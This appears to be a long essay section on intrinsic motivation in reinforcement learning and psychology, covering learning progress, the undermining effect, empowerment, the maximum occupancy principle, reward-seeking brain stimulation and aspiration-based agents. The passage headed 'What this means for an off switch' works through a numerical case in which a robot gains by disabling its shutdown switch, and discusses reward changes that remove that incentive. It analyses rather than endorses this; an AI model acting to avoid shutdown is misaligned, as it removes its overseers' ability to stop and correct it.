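The bound depends on the agent losing reward when its error rises. Suppose the agent neglects the activity until its error climbs from 0.6 back to 0.9, then practises until it is 0.6 again. Signed progress gives a net reward of zero for this cycle, because the agent loses 0.3 and then regains it. Absolute progress gives 0.3 for forgetting and another 0.3 for relearning, so the agent can collect 0.6 per cycle forever.

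In *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) nevertheless argue for rewarding the absolute value of progress. If a task changes or the agent starts to forget a skill, its errors rise, and signed progress steers the agent away from the task just when it needs more practice. The paper also points out that people explore more after a sudden change. In one experiment, exploratory responses rose from 5 per cent to 40 per cent within three or four trials of a task change, then slowly fell back. A reward for surprise would produce the same jump, so its better evidence is a study of mental arithmetic in which absolute progress explained people's behavior and pupil size better than signed progress did.

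Both sides can be right, because the danger depends on how the agent uses the measure. MAGELLAN uses absolute progress only to choose the next goal, and the agent then earns its reward for succeeding, so returning to a forgotten skill helps the agent relearn it. An agent that planned ahead to maximize the sum of absolute changes would have a reason to let its skills lapse. Similarly, Gershman keeps the sign in his measure because an agent that seeks prediction errors of either sign may spend much of its time in states that turn out worse than expected.

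Absolute values also turn noise into apparent progress. Suppose an agent guesses coin tosses and compares its success rates in two blocks of ten guesses. Its true success rate is always one half, but the two measured rates will differ by about 0.18 on average. If the reward is the absolute difference, the agent keeps earning reward from noise, and the noisy-television problem returns. Signed differences cancel out over time, although an agent that always picks the activity with the best recent result may still favor an activity because of a lucky streak. Blocks of 100 guesses reduce the average absolute difference to about 0.06, but the agent then takes longer to detect real progress.

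Jürgen Schmidhuber's earlier method, proposed in 1991, compared the agent's error on one experience just before and just after learning from it. Oudeyer and colleagues note that chance can easily distort this comparison and that the method doesn't suit learners that memorize examples. A learner that stores the result of a coin toss can immediately "predict" that toss perfectly, which looks like progress even though the next toss is as uncertain as before. Their algorithm therefore averages many errors on different experiences.

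### Do people follow learning progress?

Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, asked 382 people to guess which foods various cartoon monsters liked. In three families of monsters, the food preferences followed rules of increasing difficulty, and in a fourth they were random. After practicing with each family, participants made 250 free choices of which family to guess about.

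Models fitted people's choices best when they included learning progress, but success rates also mattered. Participants told to learn as much as possible for a test picked the random family 36.92 per cent of the time, well above the 25 per cent expected by chance. Those told to choose freely picked it 23.43 per cent of the time. An agent that followed learning progress accurately would have left the random family fairly quickly. People trying to learn seem to have been drawn to whatever they were worst at, and they may not have realized that the random family was unlearnable.

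Even so, 52 of the 186 people who were not told to learn mastered all three learnable families, compared with 88 of the 196 who expected a test. People who chose intermediate levels of difficulty did best.

Two other experiments, both by Poli, Meyer and colleagues, used patterns that were predictable but noisy. *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* found that people were more likely to stay in an environment while they were making more progress, and that both expected progress and novelty influenced where they went next. *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (2024) found similar preferences in 102 children who guessed where characters were hiding. Neither study suggests that learning progress alone explains exploration.

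The more recent *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* reports that the effort people expect to spend does not affect their curiosity. This is harder to fit to the theory, because if curiosity tracked improvement per minute, a slow answer should seem less interesting than a quick one. Curiosity may instead track the total amount a person expects to learn, or curiosity about a single answer may work differently from the choice of an activity to practise.

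*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared 175 people with five language models in a potion-brewing game. On each turn, players chose one of six potions and tried to work out its recipe. A player could succeed every time by repeating one known recipe, but would then do badly in a surprise test on all the potions. People received no extra reward for learning more recipes, yet they gradually explored and learned, and they differed widely in which potions they chose. Most of the models either kept using one solution or performed poorly. The main tests ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, but prompting models to reason step by step brought only limited improvement. A check with GPT-5.4 on the same on-screen game that people played led to the same conclusions.

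## Autonomy as reward

The people in the potion game chose which recipe to work on. In self-determination theory, this freedom matters in its own right, and autonomy is a basic human need alongside competence. Autonomy here means the feeling of acting by choice rather than under pressure. It is easy to confuse with mastery over the environment, which is close to what White meant by effectance, and with the number of different futures an agent could bring about.

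A person can have many options, be skilled, or act by their own choice, and can have one of these without another. A monk who has willingly taken a vow of silence has given up many options but may feel that he is living exactly as he chose. A conscript who drives a tank well has mastered the machine but has no say in where it goes. A tourist with a rail pass can travel to hundreds of towns but may struggle to order lunch in any of them. Researchers have good formulas for the range of options available, but most experiments on people concern whether they feel they are acting by their own choice.

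### When the pay stops

If people need to feel that they act by choice, then paying them for something they already enjoy could make them enjoy it less. *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?* describes the first tests. In 1971 Edward Deci studied people solving puzzles and writing headlines for a student newspaper. In 1973 Mark Lepper and colleagues studied nursery-school children, choosing the half who had shown the most interest in a new drawing activity. In both studies some participants received a tangible reward, and after the rewards ended they did less of the activity than those who had received none. Psychologists call this the undermining effect.

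Praise tends to have the opposite effect. When people hear that they are good at a task, they put more effort into it after the praise stops, according to *The brain correlates of the effects of monetary and verbal rewards*. Deci and Ryan explain both results with cognitive evaluation theory, a part of self-determination theory, which holds that a reward's effect depends on how it changes a person's feelings of self-determination and competence. A prize can make people feel controlled, while praise mainly gives them information about their ability.

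Deci, Richard Koestner and Ryan combined 128 studies in *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (1999). They measured effects in standard deviations, written d, and sorted rewards by what a participant had to do to get them:

| Reward given for | Later free-choice activity (d) |
|---|---|
| Taking part | −0.40 |
| Finishing the task | −0.36 |
| Doing the task well | −0.28 |

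If scores follow a bell curve, a d of −0.40 means that about 66 per cent of unrewarded people would do more of the activity than the average rewarded person. Self-reported interest fell less, by 0.15 with rewards for taking part and 0.17 with rewards for finishing.

Judy Cameron and David Pierce's 1994 meta-analysis had found, by contrast, that rewards do not reduce intrinsic motivation overall. According to Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), Cameron and Pierce told teachers not to hesitate to use incentive systems and recommended abandoning cognitive evaluation theory. Cameron, Banko and Pierce then answered the 1999 analysis in *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*, whose subtitle calls those effects a myth. They found that rewards for boring tasks increased later activity, as did praise for interesting ones. For interesting tasks, rewards did harm when they were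 tangible, promised in advance and only loosely tied to performance.

The two sides agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Both find that praise helps and that a promised prize can reduce interest in something people enjoy. They disagree partly about whether to include boring tasks in the average, since people have little intrinsic motivation for those tasks that a reward could undermine. Their main disagreement is about rewards for doing well, which reduced later activity in the 1999 analysis but had no effect or a positive one in the critics' analysis. Nearly all the studies used simple tasks such as puzzles and drawing, so we can't infer much from either analysis about how a salary affects a career.

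The argument continues in newer work. *Do Immediate External Rewards Really Enhance Intrinsic Motivation?* describes experiments by Woolley and colleagues in which a bonus paid immediately after a task raised intrinsic motivation, compared with a delayed bonus or none.

It is also uncertain whether a loss of felt choice causes the undermining. In a 1972 experiment, tangible rewards reduced fifth-graders' interest in some games, but when the researchers asked 36 rewarded children a week later why they had played, only two mentioned the reward. The behaviorist Alyce Dickinson suggested in 1989 that people may tire of an activity through repetition. If payment makes them repeat it more, boredom would look like undermining. More direct evidence about choice comes from a physical education class, where students reported more intrinsic motivation when the instructor let them make some decisions.

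### Looking for a formula for felt choice

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent doesn't show the undermining effect. Suppose drawing gives an agent 1 point of intrinsic reward and the designer adds a prize of 2 points. The agent learns to expect 3. When the prize ends, the agent still expects 3 at first, so it draws more than an agent that never received a prize. Once its estimate has fallen to 1, the two agents behave alike, because the prize didn't change the intrinsic reward for drawing.

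To reproduce undermining, a designer would have to make the reward for drawing depend on why the agent thinks it is drawing. The designer could multiply the 1 point by a number that falls from 1 towards 0 as the agent attributes its behavior to the prize. The harder part is building an agent that forms beliefs about its own motives and specifying how prizes, praise and orders change those beliefs.

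Counting options doesn't provide that rule. A child drawing for a prize has the same paper and pens as one drawing for fun, so she could produce the same pictures. *Active Inference* (2026) comes a little closer by noting that an agent's effective options shrink once it is optimizing an objective, because it would no longer choose many of the actions open to it. A strong enough prize would narrow the child's options in this way, but so would a passion for drawing, and self-determination theory treats the two as opposites.

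Mastery is easier to connect to a formula. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) cites studies in which people doing a control task grew frustrated when their actions had little influence and performed better when their actions had more. Those studies measured influence as empowerment, which is also the standard measure of how many futures an agent can reach.

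### Empowerment

*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) uses the example of a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle to open, because it lets them do something they otherwise couldn't. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 to measure this kind of preparedness.

Empowerment is the maximum information an agent's actions can carry about its future observations:

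E(s) = max I(A; S′)

Here s is the current state, A is the agent's action and S′ is what it observes afterwards. I(A; S′) is their mutual information, the number of bits an observer would learn about the outcome from knowing the action. The maximum is over all probability distributions over the agent's actions. If every action has one certain outcome, empowerment is log₂ of the number of different outcomes the agent can reach.

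Suppose the patrolling robot is on a grid and can move north, south, east or west, or stay put. Moving into a wall leaves it where it is.

| Position | Squares reachable in one step | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| Beside one wall | 4 | 2 bits |
| Corner | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| Dead end | 2 | 1 bit |
| Flat battery | 1 | 0 bits |

Unreliable actions contribute less to empowerment. A two-position switch that always moves to the position the robot chooses provides 1 bit. If it ends up in the wrong position 10 per cent of the time, it provides about 0.53 bits, and if it is wrong half the time, it provides none. An agent that is moved around a room at random, whatever action it takes, therefore has zero empowerment, even if it could land on many different squares.

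Empowerment distinguishes more positions when it is calculated over longer action sequences. Klyubin and colleagues calculated it for every square of a 10 × 10 maze, using sequences of five actions. The values ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, which correspond to 11 and about 46 reachable squares. Squares with a shorter average distance to the rest of the maze tended to have higher values, even though the calculation covers only five steps.

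An agent's influence on its environment adds to its empowerment only if the agent can sense the effect. In another of their experiments, a box stood in the middle of an open grid. Empowerment was highest near the box when the agent could push it and see where it went, but the box had no effect on empowerment when the agent could push it without seeing it. A box that couldn't be moved lowered empowerment nearby because it blocked the agent's path.

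Too much power can leave the agent with no preference between states. With a horizon of 100 steps, an agent in the maze could reach all 100 squares from anywhere, so every square would have the same empowerment, 6.64 bits. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". They also warn that an agent maximizing empowerment won't seek a goal that offers few options. If the robot's charger is in a corner and the robot calculates empowerment only one step ahead, it will prefer the open floor until its battery is almost flat.

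### The maximum occupancy principle

Empowerment counts what an agent could do, whether or not it does any of it. The maximum occupancy principle instead rewards the agent for actually varying what it does. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, define the value of a state as

V = E[Σ γᵗ (α H(action) + β H(next state))]

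H is entropy, the average surprise of a random outcome. H(action) is high when the agent spreads its choices over many actions, and H(next state) is high when the same action can have many results. The weights α and β set how much each entropy counts. The sum runs over all future steps t and includes no term for a task or points.

When every action has one certain result, the second entropy is zero. With α = 1, an agent that chooses among four actions with equal probability then earns ln 4, or about 1.39 nats, at every step. With γ = 0.9, continuing forever is worth 1.39/0.1, or about 13.9. In a terminal state, the agent's only action is to stay there, so the entropy is ln 1 = 0 at every later step and the state is worth 0.

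The agent therefore avoids endings even though they carry no penalty. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this an implicit survival instinct. Suppose one of the four actions is always fatal. The optimal policy in the paper divides its choices almost evenly among the three safe actions and takes the fatal one about once in 59,000 steps. An agent that chose all four equally often would survive for four steps on average.

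The same reasoning can make behavior look purposeful. In one of their simulations, an agent lived in four rooms, each with a little food in one corner, and lost a unit of energy at every step. When its energy was low, it went straight to the food with almost no variation. When it had plenty, it wandered through all four rooms. An agent rewarded for food spent most of its time near one source, and one that moved at random starved before it had seen much. As *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) explains, the agent maximizes variety summed over the long term rather than at each moment, so it takes a few predictable steps towards food to make many unpredictable ones possible later.

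In another simulation, a mouse had to get past a cat to reach its food. It often lured the cat around an obstacle, which left the food unguarded. The mouse following the maximum occupancy principle circled clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often, while a mouse rewarded for each step it survived went clockwise up to 90 per cent of the time. This difference was not due to lifespan, because it remained when randomness was added to the survival-seeking mouse until both lived equally long on average. However, the agents were judged by how varied their behavior was, which is what the maximum occupancy agent maximizes.

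Noise affects the two rewards differently. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made one of the four rooms move the agent at random. This room offers no empowerment, but an agent with β above zero earns reward for its unpredictability. Agents with a larger β spent more time there, as in the noisy-television problem. Agents with a larger γ spent less, because they couldn't reliably get to food from a room where their actions had no effect. Without a noisy room, agents maximizing empowerment had much less varied behavior, going back and forth between the food and the middle of a room, where they had the most options.

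### One objective above all drives and goals

*How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (2026), a review of these theories, builds a general account of behavior on them. It divides motivation into three levels. The top level is a single permanent objective, such as keeping future paths varied. The middle level consists of drives, temporary needs such as thirst. The bottom level consists of goals, plans with an end, such as walking to one of two nearby wells. Drinking achieves the goal and ends the drive, but the objective remains and will produce new drives and goals.

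According to the review, an animal drinks so that it can keep moving and exploring. This reverses Singh and colleagues' account, in which exploration is rewarding because it eventually helps an animal to reproduce. Pain and fatigue fit the review's account as warnings that a terminal state is near.

The review's main argument is that a single objective that never switches off avoids an infinite regress. If an animal has several reward functions, something has to determine which one is active. If that is another reward function, a further one has to determine when it applies, and so on. The review calls this the "homungoalus" problem, after the homunculus, the little person inside the head who would need a smaller person inside his own.

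But the argument only shows that the chain has to stop somewhere. A fixed reward function that adds up food, water and safety would also stop it, and the review itself mentions survival as another possible objective. Drives could also compete directly, without a higher goal to rank them, and the strongest would win, as in the homeostatic agents that had a separate learner for each need.

The review's evidence from animals counts against the theory that they only maximize food. Monkeys will give up some reward for information they cannot use. Rats prefer exploring a maze to staying in a home cage with free food, and zebrafish keep swimming when every place is equally rewarding and prey is close by. These results don't favor path variety over novelty, learning progress or a need for stimulation, because all four predict much the same behavior.

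Brain recordings are a more specific test. When mice explored an open arena without rewards, their brains released dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning from reward, during movements such as rearing or running. A mouse was then more likely to repeat that movement, and its sequence of movements became more varied. The review suggests that the dopamine may signal how surprising an action is, as the maximum occupancy reward does. The greater variety fits this suggestion well, but any reward would produce the repetition.

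The review also sets out a paradox for each theory. The one for the maximum occupancy principle is the "grand roulette", a casino wheel with a vast number of possible bets. With 1,000 bets available at every step and γ = 0.9, the wheel is worth about 69, compared with 13.9 for a life with four options. A gambler who followed the principle would leave the table to eat, so as not to die, and then come back. Most people would call this an addiction, but it counts as a rich life under the formula. The review treats such paradoxes as caricatures that could help researchers design experiments to tell the theories apart, and lists how to do so among its open questions.

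The review also distinguishes intrinsic from extrinsic reward in a new way, calling a reward intrinsic if it depends on the agent's own policy. The maximum occupancy reward qualifies because an action earns more the less likely the agent was to choose it. The review gives empowerment as another example, but this is doubtful. Salge and colleagues point out that the distribution of actions in the empowerment formula is not the one the agent follows. An agent in an open square has 2.32 bits of empowerment whatever its policy, so empowerment depends only on where the agent is and how its environment works.

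### High reward without discovery

For the same reason, empowerment doesn't fade with experience, unlike a count bonus or a reward for learning progress. An open square provides 2.32 bits on every visit. If the designer rewards the robot with its empowerment at every step and γ = 0.9, standing still on an open square has a return of 23.2, and standing still in a corner has a return of 15.8. The robot can get the higher return by finding an open square and staying there, without learning what is in the next room.

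Salge and colleagues accept this. They write that empowerment is "not designed to *explore*" and that high empowerment is "perfectly satisfactory" even when the agent knows little about its surroundings. They see empowerment as a complement to curiosity, useful for choosing where to be once the agent knows how its actions work. Because empowerment does not reward knowledge, it favored play in the alarm environment.

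An agent that varies its behavior is more active, but it doesn't have to discover anything either. It can wander forever around a room it knows perfectly and earn the full 1.39 at every step. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues say that their agents find certain places interesting "regardless of experience", whereas a curious agent's interest depends on what it has already seen.

These statements assume that the agent knows what its actions do. *Active Inference* distinguishes objective empowerment, the control an agent could have, from subjective empowerment, the control it believes it has. An agent that hasn't discovered that a door opens will underestimate its options when it is in front of the door. In the paper's simulations, subjective empowerment rose as the agent explored. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) also reports results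 with an approximate form of empowerment, since the exact value takes a lot of computation. Learning can therefore change this reward without using it up, because the agent's estimate settles at the true value once its model is accurate.

### What this means for an off switch

Both rewards fit the definition of a non-terminating reward, and both fall when the agent is switched off. A robot that is off has one possible future, so its empowerment is zero. Salge and colleagues equate zero empowerment with death and say that maximizing empowerment gives an agent a natural drive to avoid death.

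The maximum occupancy example shows how large the incentive can be. If a guard switches the robot off for good with a probability of 5 per cent at each step, the robot's return falls from 13.9 to 1.39/(1 − 0.9 × 0.95), or about 9.6. Suppose the robot can disable the switch by spending one step on a fixed action, which earns no entropy, and the guard still has a 5 per cent chance of switching it off during that step. That plan is worth 0.95 × 0.9 × 13.9, or about 11.9, so the robot does better to disable the switch.

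Any agent that expects more reward from continuing than from stopping has a similar incentive, as a later section discusses. These two rewards stand out because the incentive exists without any task and doesn't weaken as the robot gains experience. By contrast, as its building becomes familiar, a robot exploring for a count bonus would lose less reward by being switched off.

A real agent would resist shutdown only if it had a model in which the off switch leads to a terminal state, an action that affects the switch, and a horizon long enough to connect them. For example, a robot that calculates one-step empowerment won't react to a guard who is still ten steps away. The agents in these simulations avoided starvation, predators and falls, but no experiment described here gave them an off switch, so resistance to shutdown is an inference from the formulas.

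A small change to the maximum occupancy reward removes the agent's incentive to avoid terminal states. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues consider a version that scores the agent's choices relative to a default policy. If the default is to choose all actions equally often, the reward at each step becomes H(action) − ln N, where N is the number of actions available. With four equally likely actions this is ln 4 − ln 4 = 0, so continuing forever is worth 0, the same as a terminal state. The agent then has no reason to avoid being switched off or starving. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues reject this version as the opposite of occupying path space.

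A robot could also be rewarded for someone else's options. If a guard can turn the robot on or off with a switch, he has 1 bit of control over it, which he loses if the switch breaks. A robot rewarded for the guard's empowerment would lose reward by disabling the switch. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues ran a related simulation in which an agent could open or close a fence that confined its pet. The agent left the fence open about half the time when only its own actions counted toward its reward, and almost always when unpredictable changes in the world, including the pet's movements, counted equally.

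That agent valued the pet's unpredictability, not its welfare, and a reward for a person's empowerment similarly leaves out what the person wants. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) defines empowerment for a person who shares an environment with a robot, and notes that the formula has no variable for the person's goal. A robot could give the guard 1 bit of empowerment through either a working off switch or a lamp that he never uses, and the reward would be the same.

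## Pleasure, wanting and habituation

A child who spends an afternoon building block towers would probably say it is fun. None of the intrinsic rewards described so far includes a term for fun, and an agent could maximize novelty, learning progress or open options whether or not it felt anything. In people, pleasure often accompanies exploration, so it may be what keeps them exploring.

### Interest and enjoyment

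Psychologists use "positive affect" as a general term for pleasant feelings, from a moment of amusement to a cheerful mood that lasts all day. Some use it more narrowly. A popular questionnaire from 1988, the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule, measures positive affect by asking people how interested, excited, alert and determined they feel, among other things, so a calm, contented person may score low. If people with high scores also persist longer at a task, the link is partly circular, because feeling determined counts towards the score.

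Interest and enjoyment can also occur separately. A documentary about a plane crash can be interesting without being enjoyable, and people enjoy comedies they know by heart. Interest probably explains exploration better than enjoyment does, since it draws people towards things they don't yet know.

Barbara Fredrickson's broaden-and-build theory, first published in 1998, gives positive emotions a function. They broaden the range of thoughts and actions that come to mind, whereas fear narrows a person's thoughts to escaping. Joy brings an urge to play, and interest brings an urge to explore. The skills and friendships that people build in the process outlast these brief feelings.

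Fredrickson and Christine Branigan tested the broadening claim in 2005 by showing students film clips that were amusing, calming, neutral or upsetting. The students then judged which of two figures was more like a third, such as a triangle made of small squares. Those who had seen a pleasant clip were more likely than those who had seen a neutral one to choose the figure with the same overall shape, which suggests broader attention. They also listed more things they felt like doing.

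In 2008 Philip Gable and Eddie Harmon-Jones found that a film of tempting desserts narrowed people's attention compared with a funny film about cats. Both films were pleasant, but the desserts also made people want something. In separate work, Fredrickson and Marcial Losada had claimed that people flourish when their positive emotions outnumber their negative ones by about 2.9 to 1, but critics showed in 2013 that the mathematics behind this ratio was invalid. That error doesn't affect the film experiments, but they measured attention over a few minutes, not how long people keep exploring.

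### Liking and wanting

The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson distinguish the pleasure of an outcome, which they call "liking", from the pull towards it, which they call "wanting". A smoker who craves cigarettes but no longer enjoys them has wanting with little liking. Both differ from the reward signal in reinforcement learning, which is only a number.

Rats can't describe their pleasure, so Berridge and Robinson measured liking by the rats' facial reactions to tastes. Rats lick their lips at sugar and gape at bitter tastes, much as human babies do. When the researchers destroyed nearly all the dopamine in rats' brains, the rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding, but they still licked their lips at sugar as before. In a later experiment, mice with a mutation that raised their dopamine ran to sugar more eagerly than normal mice but showed no more signs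 of liking it. Dopamine therefore seems to matter for wanting but not for liking. These facial reactions are only indirect evidence of pleasure, because rats still make them when their forebrain is disconnected from the brainstem.

An animal can want an outcome before it has ever enjoyed it. A blog post by Steve, which he has since marked as partly mistaken, describes an experiment by Berridge and Mike Robinson. Whenever a lever appeared, a device sprayed extremely salty water into the rats' mouths, and they learned to avoid the lever. The researchers then injected the rats with chemicals that create a strong need for salt. The next time the lever appeared, the rats went straight to it and gnawed it, although it delivered no salt water this time and they had never needed salt before.

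An agent that only learns from past rewards would still avoid the lever, because its value estimate for the lever is low and it has no new experience to correct that estimate. An agent using the homeostatic formula could behave like the rats if it remembered that salt followed the lever and knew how salt would change its internal state. It could then recalculate the reward as soon as the need arose. Steve doubts that a brain can run its full reward calculation on imagined outcomes, and suggests instead that thinking about salt becomes rewarding when the body needs it.

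### Rats that stimulated their own brains

The best-known evidence of a reward without normal satiation came from a misplaced electrode. According to *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* (Norgren, 2015), Olds was new to brain surgery and missed his target in a rat's midbrain. He put the rat on a table and switched on a weak current whenever it was in a particular spot, such as a corner. The rat kept going back there.

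Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, let rats press a lever to send electric current into their own brains. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, the lever delivered current during a three-hour period and did nothing during a 30-minute period. The researchers divided the time into 30-second intervals and counted those in which the rat pressed at least once. Rats with electrodes in the septal area, near the middle of the brain, pressed often and regularly. Rats with electrodes at some other sites avoided the current or were indifferent to it.

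Olds (1958) reports in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* that a rat that got no current pressed a pedal about 25 times in the first hour and five times or fewer in each hour after that. Rats with electrodes towards the back of the hypothalamus often pressed about 5,000 times an hour, and each press gave a shock of at most half a second. They kept up the same rate in daily one-hour sessions for months.

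Whether the rats became satiated depended on the electrode's site. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. A rat with an electrode in the septal area pressed 1,000 times in a daily one-hour session, but only 1,000 times in total when it had access to the pedal for 24 hours. Olds took this as genuine satiation. Hunger also affected pressing at some sites. At one level of current, a hungry rat pressed three times as often as it did when full. Rolls, Burton and Mora (1980), in *Neurophysiological analysis of brain stimulation reward*, similarly found that monkeys worked less for stimulation at some sites once they had eaten their fill.

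Sceptics suggested that each shock might leave something like an itch, which the next shock relieved. Olds tested this by making rats run through a maze for the shocks. Any itch from the previous day's shocks would have been long gone by the first run of each day. The rats still learned to reach the reward, and their average time on that first run fell from over 100 seconds on day one to about 50, 30 and then 12 seconds on the following days.

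In *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, Routtenberg and Lindy (1965) let food-deprived rats press one bar for food or another for brain stimulation. Some pressed for stimulation at the expense of the food they needed to survive. In *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*, Olds describes a similar experiment in which rats had 45 minutes a day at a food pedal, just long enough to eat a healthy amount. When a second pedal offered stimulation, they gave up food almost entirely and would have starved if the experimenter had not stepped in.

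The time limit made this choice unusually dangerous because time spent at one pedal left less time for the other. In *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation*, rats received continuous stimulation of a reward pathway for up to six weeks. They lost weight at first, stabilized within one to three weeks, and then gained weight while the current was still on. The paper claims this refutes the idea that such stimulation overrides the need to eat. It shows that the current itself need not stop a rat from eating, but these rats didn't have to choose between pressing and eating, so the earlier results still stand.

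These experiments also led Olds to a different account of how a reward stops. Stimulating the brain's "feeding center" made rats eat, and they worked hard for that stimulation. Stimulating the "satiety center" stopped them from eating, and they avoided it. If reward came from reducing a drive, the rats should have had the opposite preferences. Olds concluded that eating encourages more eating until a separate satiation mechanism stops it. On this view, stimulation through an electrode may bypass that mechanism, so the reward would continue.

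Pressing a lever measures wanting, although newspapers called these sites pleasure centers and psychologists at the time also equated reward with pleasure. In 1991 Berridge and Elliot Valenstein found that stimulation that made rats eat did not increase their signs of liking sugar. The target of the wanting produced at one site can also change. Urstadt and Berridge (2020), in *Optogenetic mapping of feeding and self-stimulation within the lateral hypothalamus*, used laser light to activate neurons. In one part of the hypothalamus, this at first made rats eat a lot but work only a little for the light. After repeated sessions, the same rats worked more for the light and ate less.

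### Habituation

Habituation is a decline in an animal's response to a stimulus after repeated exposure. It can make a reward less rewarding even if the animal still needs it. A diner who doesn't want more soup may still welcome dessert, because her response to the soup has faded and she isn't simply full. That response may recover after a break or a change of food.

*Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* points out that habituation to a reinforcer conflicts with a basic principle of learning. A reinforcer is by definition a reward that strengthens the behavior that produces it, so repeating it should increase that behavior. Under habituation, however, repeating a stimulus weakens the response to it. Both can happen in turn, as when a rat learns to press a lever faster over its first few food pellets but slows down later in the session. In contrast, the pressing of the rats with hypothalamic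 electrodes showed no sign of satiation or habituation.

People seem to get used to good fortune as well as to flavors. The "hedonic treadmill" is the idea that a pay rise or a new car makes people happier only until they come to expect it. Suppose a person repeatedly receives a reward of 1, and her expectation starts at 0 and moves halfway towards 1 after each reward. If her satisfaction is the reward minus her expectation, it will be 1, then 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125.

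### Agents that are hard to satisfy

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, asked why evolution would produce creatures that adapt like this and compare what they have with what they want. They used the optimal reward framework, as Singh and colleagues did in the worm experiment, and gave their agents the reward

f = w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ)

Here r is the objective reward, such as 1 for being at the food. Q is the agent's current estimate of the value of its action, so the second term is low when the agent already expected to do well. ρ is an aspiration level, a target that the designer sets. The weights determine how much each term counts, and the researchers searched for the weights and aspiration level that maximized the agent's objective reward.

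The agents lived on a 7 × 7 grid with walls, two poisonous squares and two that were hard to leave. In one version, an agent that found the food could stay there. In another, it moved to a random square each time it reached the food. In a third, it could stay at the food, but the food moved to a different corner every 1,250 steps. The best agents of each type earned these average totals of objective reward:

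| Environment | Objective reward only | Expectation only | Comparison only | Expectation and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food stays put (2,500 steps) | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Agent moved after eating (12,500 steps) | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Food moves (5,000 steps) | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

A row of four squares with food in the last one shows why comparison helps. With ρ = 0.95, an empty square gives the agent a reward of −0.95. The agent soon values visited squares below zero, so it moves on to unvisited ones, which it still values at zero. An agent rewarded only for food values all the empty squares at zero and wanders until it finds the food by chance.

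Low expectations also help the agent adapt when the food moves. With γ = 0.99, an agent that receives 1 at every step values the food square at 100, so it takes a long time to give up on the square after the food has gone. The comparison agent gets 0.05 a step and values the square at 5. Adding the expectation term with a weight of 1 lowers the value to 1.04. Rearranging the learning rule shows that this weight has the same effect as halving the rewards and the discount factor and doubling the learning rate, so the agent gives up quickly partly because it heavily discounts future rewards.

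High aspirations can make an agent perform worse. On a larger 13 × 13 grid, where food was harder to reach, the comparison agent averaged 103 points, or 130 with the expectation term added. In a simplified version that always returned agents to the start after eating, a comparison agent began to avoid the food. It had visited the unrewarding start so often that it had learned a very negative value for that location, and eating sent it back there.

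### The cost in satisfaction

Dubey and colleagues treat the reward f as the agent's momentary happiness, which they admit is a simplification. By this measure, the agents that earned the most were usually moderately unhappy. An agent with an aspiration level of −0.1 would receive 0.1 at every empty square, so it would be happy there and would probably never find the food.

Their second set of experiments showed the drawback more clearly. An agent chose repeatedly among ten options with random payoffs, the best of which averaged 1 point. When the options were quite different, agents with a fixed aspiration level averaged 4,649 points over 5,000 choices, compared with 4,384 for agents that had none. When the options were nearly identical, agents that compared payoffs with an aspiration level did no better but still received lower subjective rewards. When all the payoffs drifted constantly,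 the agents that earned the most raised their aspiration level by 0.005 at every step, and they became less and less satisfied.

The comparison agents' gains partly reflect a weak baseline, since the ordinary agents had no exploration bonus. In the task with ten quite different options, a standard method that favors rarely tried options averaged 4,876 points, more than any comparison agent. The comparison agents also benefited from an aspiration level that the researchers had tuned to each environment.

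### A positive number is not a feeling

A reward of −0.95 isn't necessarily a sign of misery, because an agent that never receives a negative reward can behave in exactly the same way. In the row of four squares, the aspiration level subtracts 0.95 from every reward. Suppose a second agent has no aspiration level, but its value estimates all start at 95, which is 0.95/(1 − 0.99), instead of 0. Each of its estimates will always be 95 points higher than the first agent's, so both agents will rank their actions in the same way and make the same choices. Dubey and colleagues concluded from their tests that high starting estimates can't replace comparison, but the match is exact when the aspiration level is fixed and there is no terminal state.

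The second agent receives 1 at the food and 0 elsewhere, so by their definition it is never unhappy. If two agents that behave identically can have rewards with opposite signs, we can't tell from the sign alone which one feels good, or whether either feels anything. A stronger case for feeling would need a theory of which physical or computational processes produce it, and evidence that the agent has them.

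The name given to a reward can obscure this gap. In *Hedonic Value*, Cos, Cañamero and colleagues gave an agent a reward that depends on its simulated nutrition, stamina and restlessness. They call the result "hedonic value", by analogy with the greater pleasure of eating on an empty stomach. The formula helps the agent keep its internal variables stable, which is what they set out to test, but it would work equally well if they had called it "priority".

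### Does pleasure keep exploration going?

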